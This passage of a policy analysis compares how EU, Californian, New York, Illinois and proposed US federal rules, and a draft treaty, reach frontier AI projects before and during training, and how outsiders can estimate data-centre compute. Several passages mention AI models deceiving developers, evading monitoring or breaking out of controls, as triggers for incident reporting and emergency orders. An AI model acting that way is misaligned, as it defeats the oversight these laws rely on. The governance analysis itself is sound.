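The guidelines narrow this gap by treating a company's internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A company that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in Paris would be covered. It is less clear whether a company that uses a model only to research its successor would be. The company could argue that no current product depends on this research, and the Commission could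 answer that the successor is the product. Either way, internal use comes after most of the training, so it would give officials early notice only if the company had planned that use from the start.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, run its own evaluations of a model and require the provider to withdraw the model from the market.

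### California

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The codified text published by Counsel Stack defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, for which the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold of 10^26 operations.

For a developer that has only begun training, the definition of a frontier developer requires both an act and an intention, as the law of attempt does. Starting a training run isn't enough by itself, because thousands of companies and universities train models. A company can also plan an enormous run, raise the money, buy the chips and assemble the data without becoming a frontier developer, as long as it hasn't started training. The start of training is much easier to date than the "substantial step" used in attempt law, and the developer need only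 intend to use a certain amount of computing.

The definition can also cover a developer that changes its plans. Suppose a company trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations last year and now decides to add 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. California counts later training towards the total, so the company now intends to use 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold, on a model whose training it has already started. It arguably becomes a frontier developer when it makes that decision, before the additional training begins. Conversely, a company that starts a run intended to pass the threshold but abandons it at 3 × 10^25 has not reached the threshold and no longer intends to, so it should fall outside the definition, whatever its reason for stopping.

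The law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" using more than 10^26 operations, and no such model exists when a training run begins. Read literally, the definition means that nobody can be training a frontier model until the run has passed the threshold, which would leave the words "intends to use" with no effect. A court would probably avoid that reading, since judges try to give every part of a statute some effect. It could hold that a person can initiate the training of a frontier model that does not exist yet, much as a person can attempt a murder although nobody has died.

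This reading settles who is a frontier developer, but it doesn't help with duties that concern the model itself, such as reporting certain incidents that involve a frontier model. If an unfinished model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations deceived its developer and evaded monitoring, the developer could argue that no frontier model was involved. The legislature could remove the doubt by defining frontier models to include those that a developer intends to train past the threshold.

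An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), sets out all the law's duties. The following can bind a developer before it releases anything:

- Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.
- No frontier developer may mislead people about catastrophic risk from its models, or punish safety staff for reporting serious dangers.
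- Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally.
- Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months, and give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

The main duty tied to release is to publish a transparency report before or when the developer makes a new model available to others. Letting employees use the model or giving it to outside testers does not count as release.

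*California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes the law as focused on the deployment stage. That understates the duties in the list, but it is fair as a comparison with SB 1047, the bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut a model down completely in place before initial training began. SB 53 dropped these requirements. It also doesn't require developers to tell anyone that a training run is about to start, which US federal reporting rules, since withdrawn, would have required.

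The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Most kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, provided that the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore go unreported if it hurt nobody.

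A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties can therefore begin on January 1, in the middle of a training run. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no customers would have only the lighter duties.

Starting another training run changes little for an established company under California's SB 53. Its earlier models already make it a frontier developer, its framework covers the whole company, and it owes no separate filing for the new model until release. The law's wording about initiating training matters mainly for newcomers, who don't have to publish a framework until they have substantial revenue from any source. The penalty is also small, at up to $1 million per violation according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). That is 0.002%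 of the $50 billion that OpenAI has reportedly committed to computing this year.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version the following March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a frontier developer in the same words as California's law. The definition therefore combines the same act and intention, and has the same difficulty with "was trained".

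New York's law adds a register. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of running the scheme. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but doesn't have to describe any model or planned training run.

A newcomer with enough revenue is not a frontier developer until it starts training, so the ban does not apply to it before then. Once it starts, it is a frontier developer developing a model, and it is in breach unless it has already filed. In practice it must therefore register before it begins training, although this is not stated in any provision. The rule is worded like a licence, but officials have no grounds under the Act for rejecting a complete statement. They must publish a list of the companies that have filed, so competitors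 could infer from a new name that a frontier run was probably starting.

New York's duties also depend on location. The Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If a company trained a model in Texas, with no staff in New York working on it, its duties under the Act would begin when it offered the model in New York, not when it started training.

Officials may be able to obtain earlier notice without a new law. The office that administers the Act can consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency, and these might include notice of planned training runs. A developer could object that the legislature made training the first relevant step and that a regulation can't impose obligations before it.

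Illinois's governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. The three state laws impose largely similar duties, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls them substantially harmonised in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but the Illinois act uses a different trigger. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model using computing power that meets the threshold, and it omits the words "intends to use".

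Illinois's law leaves out the developer's intention, so it is unclear when an unfinished run first counts. If a company plans a run of twice the threshold, California's duties should begin on the first day, but in Illinois the company could argue that the run doesn't count until it passes the threshold halfway through. The state could reply that "initiates" must refer to the beginning of a run. But then the company's status on the first day would depend on how much computing it will eventually use, and the only evidence of that is its plan, so its intention would probably still matter.

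Illinois alone requires an annual independent audit, and when that duty starts depends on when a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company qualifies, whichever is later. A newcomer with enough revenue might begin a six-month training run in the summer of 2028. If it qualified on the first day, it would have to hire an auditor about halfway through the run. If it qualified only on crossing the compute threshold, the run might end before the audit duty started. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework, but does not have to certify that the run is safe.

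Large frontier developers in Illinois must file disclosure statements from January 2027, a year before they need a framework. An earlier version of the bill, engrossed by the General Assembly, followed New York's law in barring them from developing a frontier model without a current statement. Both that version and the New York law set the civil penalty for failing to file at $1,000 a day. A company that wanted to keep its first frontier training run secret could easily afford the $365,000 penalty for a full year.

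### Reviews that developers impose on themselves

In November 2026 OpenAI described an internal review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. During research the company relies on keeping the model in an isolated environment. Once employees begin to use it, the company focuses on testing its alignment and closely monitoring its behaviour, and at release it also focuses on preventing misuse. Both reviews require an existing model, so they come later than notice under the AI Act. OpenAI also wants safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which would fall between that notice and the reviews. However, it describes full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

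Such reviews can delay a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Kolter said the committee had formally asked for a delay "two times" and had often held up a final review by asking for more information. This is evidence that the committee uses its powers near the end of a project, but not that anyone at OpenAI can stop a large training run from starting.

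State law can turn these internal rules into legal duties. A large frontier developer must follow the framework it publishes, and in New York and Illinois it faces a penalty if it doesn't. If a developer committed in its framework to a safety review before every large pre-training run, skipping the review would break the law. A company can therefore make its own legal duties begin earlier than the statute does. It can also remove the commitment, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

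This gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep ambitious promises out of the framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU, while its older Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. A commitment that appears only in the older document may not be enforceable under the state laws, even if it would apply earlier in a project.

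### The triggers compared

The table shows how each law applies to a company that is training its first frontier model. The state duties in the fourth column are those of a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

| Law | Trigger | Mental element | Earliest duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model reaches 10^25 FLOP, or the provider learns that it will | Knowledge that the model will cross the threshold, and a plan to place it on the EU market | Notice within two weeks, possibly before training starts | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
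| California, SB 53 | Starting to train a model | Intention to use more than 10^26 operations | Safety framework, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, from the start of training | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Starting to train a model at least partly in New York | Intention to use more than 10^26 operations | Disclosure statement, already on file when training starts | $1,000 a day for failing to file; for other breaches, $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one |
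| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (from January 2027) | Starting to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, or possibly passing that total | None stated | Disclosure statement; safety framework and audit from 2028 | $1,000 a day for failing to file, in the engrossed bill; for other breaches, $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one |

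## AI proposals that reach plans and purchases

For almost fifteen months, the US government had a policy that applied earlier in a project than any of these laws. Executive Order 14110, signed by President Joe Biden on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing very powerful AI models, or "demonstrating an intent to develop" them, and from anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster. A 2024 California bill would have required safety measures before training began, and a draft treaty would require governments to register clusters barely larger than two servers. None of the three is in force, and most of the bills Congress considered in 2026 would begin oversight later in a project.

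### Reporting plans to the Commerce Department

The order set the training threshold at 10^26 operations, the figure the state laws later adopted, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support the national defence.

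The department began with a compulsory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it believed were developing or planning such models. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed regular reports instead. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) describes the proposal as covering both AI developers and computing providers. Under the text printed in the Federal Register (2024), any American person or company would have to notify the bureau each quarter if it was doing either of two things, or planned to do so within six months:

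- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster that could exceed 10^20 operations per second and had internal connections faster than 300 gigabits per second

The second trigger covered machines that could complete a reportable run in about a month. A cluster of exactly 10^20 operations per second that achieved 40% of its peak would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster a fifth of that size would take almost five months. Its owner would not have to report the purchase, but whoever used it for the run would have to report the run. The proposal also dropped the order's condition that the machines be in a single data centre, which would have let a developer avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two sites.

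The first notice could be a short email. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete reply, and seven days to clarify anything still unclear. The questions had to cover the company's plans for training, how it protected the training process and the model's weights against attack, and the results of its safety tests. A company that had not started training could fully describe its training plans and the security it intended to have, but it would have no test results to report.

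Notices were due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. A company that planned well ahead would give between three and six months' warning. A run due to start on 1 November would first appear in the July notice. But a company that decided on 16 July to start a 100-day run on 1 August would not have to report it until 15 October. If officials sent their questions that day, the answers would be due on 14 November, five days after the run ended. The EU's rule avoids this gap because it sets a two-week limit instead of fixed dates.

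The proposal did not define "plan", so a company could say it had no plan until its board voted to fund the run. The order's phrase about demonstrating an intent suggests some outward sign, as attempt law does, whereas a company can plan a run in a private meeting. The bureau did define "knowledge", using an export control definition that includes awareness of a high probability that something will happen, but it never used the word in the duty to report. If it had applied that standard to plans, a company that thought a run very likely would have had to report it before the board approved the money.

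The proposal also did not explain whether to add successive runs together. It defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, including reinforcement learning. A developer that did 9 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and then 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning could argue that these were two runs, each below the threshold. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by counting later training towards the model's total.

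### Checking what companies report

A company that hid a plan could later claim to have changed its mind. The bureau could have tested that claim under the Defense Production Act, which lets officials demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The Act also makes a wilful failure to report punishable by up to a year in prison or a $10,000 fine. The fine is too small to matter to a large developer, but its managers would take the risk of prison seriously.

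The cluster reports would also have served as a check on the training reports. If a cloud company had declared a new cluster of 100,000 chips and none of its customers had declared a run, officials could have asked what the cluster was for. The chips might have been serving customers rather than training a model, but officials would have known where to look. The check would have worked less well for a developer with many smaller clusters.

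The duty also continued after the activity stopped, because for seven quarters after a report, a company with nothing new to declare had to say so each quarter. Such confirmations take little effort to send and make later silence suspicious. They also make concealment riskier, because falsely denying a plan to a federal agency is itself a crime. However, a company that had never reported anything did not have to confirm anything, so the developer most determined to avoid attention would have faced the fewest questions.

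The reporting burden was light. The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or eight weeks of one person's time. The bureau also promised to keep the information confidential, as the Act required, which would have eased some of the worry about a register of planned runs.

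The rule gave officials no power to refuse or delay a run. The bureau justified the rule mainly by the need to know which models the defence industry could use, how reliable and secure they were, and what weapons an enemy might develop with them. That was enough to justify asking about a plan, but requiring permission would have needed a different law.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. AGORA's database entry, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024, and the department never made it final. The order's advantage had been speed, since the department was collecting reports within three months, but because the order had not needed a vote in Congress, a later president could revoke it without one.

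### SB 1047 and the owners of clusters

California's SB 1047 covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, calculated at market prices for cloud computing when training began. A developer therefore had to forecast whether its model would be covered. Before training a covered model, it had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. It also had to publish a version of the protocol and send it to the state's attorney general, so the state would usually have learned of a newcomer's project before training began.

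A company can perform some of these duties early better than others. Network security and a shutdown mechanism do not depend on what the model will be able to do, and both are harder to add once a run is under way. A protocol is harder to write early because it has to explain how the developer will test for dangers that nobody has yet seen in the model. The first version would inevitably be general, and the bill allowed for this by requiring an annual review.

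SB 1047 did not require developers to get the state's approval. Its largest fines, up to 10% of the computing cost for a first violation, applied only if the violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped the required preparations and had no accident was more likely to face a court order than a heavy fine.

The bill also placed duties on operators of clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to identify the customer, ask about the business purpose and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator also had to keep the records for seven years, give them to the attorney general on request, and be able to switch off the customer's computing.

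Banks make a similar check when they ask new customers where their money comes from. The data centre operator sees the reservation before the training run and, apart from wanting the business, has no reason to hide the customer's purpose. But the state would learn nothing unless it asked the operator. Customer checks would be most useful against a newcomer that rents all its computing power. A developer with its own data centres has no outside operator to question it, and the largest developers increasingly have their own.

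Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly to its reliance on size. He argued that this could create a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and dropped the duties that applied before training. The veto is therefore weak evidence about whether those duties began too early.

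### Congress in 2026

The bills in Congress have followed SB 53 more than SB 1047. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, from the privacy association IAPP, connects the draft to a law that Illinois's legislature had just passed, whose audit requirement the draft would expand.

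No provision of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is triggered by a plan or a purchase. It defines a frontier developer as a company that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework and, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, hire a licensed outside body to audit them. Duties under the bill can apply during training, including one to report within 15 days if someone steals a frontier model's weights. Like the Illinois law, the draft omits California's wording on intended computing, so it is just as unclear when an unfinished training run first counts.

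Obernolte and Trahan turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. They and four colleagues introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, and it went to two House committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

#### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bases its coverage partly on spending, an early step in an AI project. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years and taken in more than $50 million in revenue. It is very large if it has spent $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion. Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that tying coverage to "substantial AI research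 and development investments" would spare smaller companies.

But the bill uses spending only to classify companies that have already started to train a frontier model. A company could spend $5 billion on chips, data and experiments without taking on any duty under the bill. A company must also have revenue to leave the lightest category, so a laboratory that had raised and spent $20 billion but had nothing to sell would stay there even after training began. If Congress had made the spending test enough by itself, the bill would have covered most projects during the experiments, when, by Denain and Wu's figures, developers spend most of their research money.

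Large developers would have to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register with a new under secretary for AI security at the Commerce Department. They could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current registration, and the penalty would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. But all these duties would begin 90 days after a company first qualifies as large. Suppose a newcomer with enough spending and revenue begins an 80-day run on 1 March 2028, after the law has taken effect. The run would finish on 20 May, but the company's registration and framework would not be due until 30 May.

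New York's law gives a newcomer no such grace period, so the company would have to register before starting the run. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names that law, along with California's and Illinois's, as a target of the clause that overrides state rules. The clause probably covers registration, as a form of transparency. If it does, the federal bill would delay the registration requirement from before the run to three months into it.

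Under the bill's definitions, a system counts as a foundation model, and therefore as a frontier model, only if someone has made it available or used it "in interstate or foreign commerce". A developer could also argue, then, that the bill doesn't cover a model still in training because nobody has used it yet. The likely answer is that lawyers included these words to connect the bill to Congress's power to regulate commerce, and that a model trained on chips from another state has some such connection.

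The bill's most important power over training is the emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This means, roughly, a present or impending risk that the model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. A company that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

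A secretary probably could not use this power before training, because the order needs a factual basis and there would be no model to examine. The power is much better suited to later training, when a model may already have passed 10^26 operations in pre-training and testers may have found that it can break out of its controls. The secretary could then stop a reinforcement learning run like the one OpenAI held back in August 2026. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and any company that took over the developer's business, making the order harder to avoid by selling the weights or retraining them slightly.

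The secretary would still need to learn of the danger. Very large developers would need a licensed outside body to assess them at least every six months, and that body would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours. All frontier developers would have to report a loss of control or theft of weights within 72 hours. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably count as a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. A newcomer that was not yet a very large developer would have no such assessor, so the secretary would depend on the newcomer's own reports or on an insider.

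The under secretary could raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

#### The Senate, Anthropic and the White House

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a broader obligation, a *duty of care* that would legally require companies to design AI products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The proposal would also let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in court. The senators had not published any text.

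A duty to design carefully could apply before training, since removing dangerous material from the data is a design decision. But courts usually apply such duties only after something has gone wrong, when they ask whether the defendant took reasonable precautions. A proposed power would allow earlier enforcement. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary might be able to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. If the secretary could ask during planning, this would resemble the 2024 questionnaires, but a company that had never announced its project would not receive the request. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

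Two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, had proposed a stricter scheme in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes compulsory testing by the Department of Energy for developers above a compute threshold, before their models reach the market. Developers would need permission to release a model, and the tests require one that is finished or nearly finished. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026.

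Anthropic has also drafted a bill, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the version that Politico obtained in October. Under it, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and only if that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine the company and its models. Some examinations might fall during training, but none of the reported terms would require a developer to disclose a planned training run or wait before starting one.

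Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic would rewrite part of it. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, gave a partial explanation, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and criticises in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said some ideas, such as those in Dario Amodei's essay on pacing AI development, were so new that Anthropic was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language. Pacing would have to affect training itself, so the draft left out the part of Anthropic's thinking most relevant to early oversight.

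A new federal policy, Trump's order of 2 June 2026, set up voluntary reviews of advanced models by federal agencies. A developer may choose to show officials a model early, or even a plan, but the order imposes no legal duty before, during or after training. Its main effect on the timing of oversight depends on whether companies see an advantage in contacting the government early.

A coalition of campaign groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute, complained in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026) that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow. The groups asked for binding standards, compulsory independent audits, and more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally". Examination before internal deployment would come earlier than most of the blocking powers in these bills, but the groups' list of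 minimum demands did not include notice of planned training runs.

### A treaty that starts with the chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, wants governments to start oversight much earlier. Its technical governance team published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and restricts research that could make small runs more powerful.

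The first trigger is possession of chips. Governments would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, and keep it in a facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s fit in two standard servers, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025. One of Nvidia's newer racks, with 72 chips, exceeds the limit roughly tenfold. The rule would apply regardless of the owner's purpose, to a hospital or a university as well as to an AI company.

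The second trigger is the size of the training run. Developers would have to report runs of 10^22 to 10^24 operations before starting them, and allow monitoring. Larger runs would be illegal, as would post-training of more than 10^23 operations. The 10^24 limit is about three times the computing used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and one hundredth of California's threshold.

The two triggers support each other, though not perfectly. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that peak, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. A single unregistered cluster could therefore do a run that ought to be reported, but would be very slow to break the ban. Twenty such clusters working together over the internet could reach 10^24 in three months, if their owners could overcome the slow connections and avoid being found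 by inspectors.

The draft would require registration when someone buys a small cluster, and would prohibit training runs above a size that many companies have already exceeded. The case for this depends almost entirely on how dangerous one thinks the next models are. If MIRI is right, inspecting a few thousand harmless projects is a small burden by comparison. Someone who considers the danger real but much less likely could accept registration only for much larger clusters and reject the rest. The draft's reasoning also supports controlling ideas, because better methods would make a fixed compute limit less protective each year. That would place duties on people who own no unusual quantity of chips, and a research ban would be much harder to define than a limit on operations.

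The table summarises what each text would require, with the American bills applied to a company training its first frontier model.

| Text | Before training | During training | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposed rule | Quarterly notice of runs and clusters planned within six months | Further notices and answers about security and tests | Trump revoked the order in January 2025; the rule never became final |
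| California, SB 1047 | Security, shutdown capability and safety protocol; customer checks by cluster operators | The same protections, and incident reports | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Great American AI Act | Nothing | Framework, audits and incident reports, depending on revenue | Discussion draft; one part became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Nothing | Incident reports; possible emergency orders; registration and framework after 90 days if large | Sent to House committees in July 2026 |
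| Senate draft | Possibly a duty to design carefully | The same duty | No published text; talks stalled in September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Nothing reported | Possibly a periodic evaluation | Anthropic is revising it |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | Nothing compulsory | Nothing compulsory | In effect |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Registration of small clusters; reports of medium-sized runs; ban on large ones | Monitoring | No government has adopted it |

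### Why a ban might have to name the steps

MIRI's draft names chips, operations and kinds of research. Other campaigners have described what they want to stop but not the steps that lead to it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

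The lawyer Katalina Hernandez explains the legal problem with such bans in *The problem with defining an "AGI ban" by outcome* (2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) If a law forbids AI that could cause human extinction, a prosecutor has to show that a particular system could cause it. The clearest proof would be the extinction itself, but then nobody would be left to prosecute. Before that, experts would disagree about what the system could do, and the developer could keep working while they argued. Hernandez concludes that a ban must identify *precursors*, earlier conditions that a developer can recognise in its own work and an official can check. The ban must also make the developer liable for reaching them, whatever it intended.

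Other fields support the argument. A company that stores explosives without a licence commits an offence even if nothing explodes. The nuclear treaty instead bans "manufacture" without defining it, and that ban proved much harder to apply than the duties to report. The order that plaintiffs want from a Californian court, to stop the development of more capable models, would be similarly hard to apply.

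The best reply is that a developer can build a catastrophically dangerous model without taking any step on a list of precursors, because nobody knows which steps lead to one. If legislators set a computing threshold, for example, a developer may legally reach the same result with a better method and a smaller run. A ban on the outcome covers every route, including those nobody has thought of. It may also deter companies before any trial, because a company that faces ruin for crossing a line it cannot locate exactly has a reason to stay well back.

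That deterrent would work on a cautious company with other ways to make money, but it would work badly on one that sincerely believed its model was safe or thought a rival was about to build the same thing. Such a company would interpret a vague ban in its own favour, and no official could point to a step that broke the law. Vagueness also does the most harm to those who pose little risk, such as a university laboratory that abandons useful research because its lawyers cannot rule out a prosecution.

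Hernandez is therefore right about enforcement, though any list will be incomplete, as the reply points out. Legislators can address both points by stating the outcome as the law's purpose, naming the precursors that trigger duties, and letting an agency add or remove precursors as methods change. The EU's AI Act already works roughly this way, through its compute presumption and the Commission's power to designate models below the compute threshold. The power to add matters as much as the original list, so the FRONTIER Act's one-way threshold is a weakness.

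An agency would also need to learn about new methods before they made the list obsolete. Under the 2024 proposal, companies would have told officials each quarter what they intended to train, which would have provided part of that information. But they would have reported only runs above a threshold, and new methods might make runs that large unnecessary.

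## What outsiders can observe before and during training

Most of these laws and proposals depend on developers to report their own projects. Officials need evidence from other sources to check those reports and to find developers that never sent one. Electricity companies, chip sellers, data-centre owners and cloud providers each see part of a frontier project, and anyone can see some of it in public records and satellite images.

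### Sites and power

If a project needs a new data centre, the site is usually the first thing outsiders can see. The electricity company may know before anyone else, because the owner has to request a connection and state how much power it wants. Some of this becomes public. Epoch AI, which maintains a database of large AI data centres, cites the grid operator MISO, which reported newly announced users of power in 2024, many of them data centres. An application alone is weak evidence, since the owner may later shrink the site, delay it or never build it.

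A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. It also gives the generators' capacity, which is often close to the site's peak power draw, though the largest AI data centres increasingly install much less backup than that. The EPA plans to let developers start building before they have a permit, which could delay this evidence.

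Once construction of a data centre starts, anyone can buy satellite images of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so anyone who notices the land being cleared may have more than a year's warning. Free satellite images show cleared land and new roofs. Commercial images, with pixels 30 centimetres across or smaller, also show outdoor equipment. Analysts distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by its cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation.

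The cooling units also allow an estimate of the site's computing capacity. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so the cooling limits how much power the chips can use. Epoch AI counts the units and their fans, estimates the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of products, and then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

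IT power is the electricity that the computers can draw. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The number of chips is IT power divided by the power needed for one chip and its share of the server. The analysts often have to infer the chip type from what the owner had bought by the previous quarter.

At a Google data centre in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

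In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Fairwater should overtake all three when Microsoft completes it in 2028, with 2,263 megawatts. Outsiders will therefore have known about that expansion at least a year ahead.

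About 80% of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that means a range of 741 to 1,452 megawatts, so Abilene could be the bigger site. When Epoch AI compared its cooling model with other evidence, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference values. But the analysts had tuned the model to the same data, so this was not an independent test.

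Errors of this size matter less than they seem to. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and as much computing capacity as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at 40% of their peak speed, that many H100s would take 36 days to perform 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold. If the estimate were wrong by a factor of 1.4, they would take between 26 and 50 days. A better measurement of the site would therefore help an official much less than knowing what its chips were doing, which nobody can see from above.

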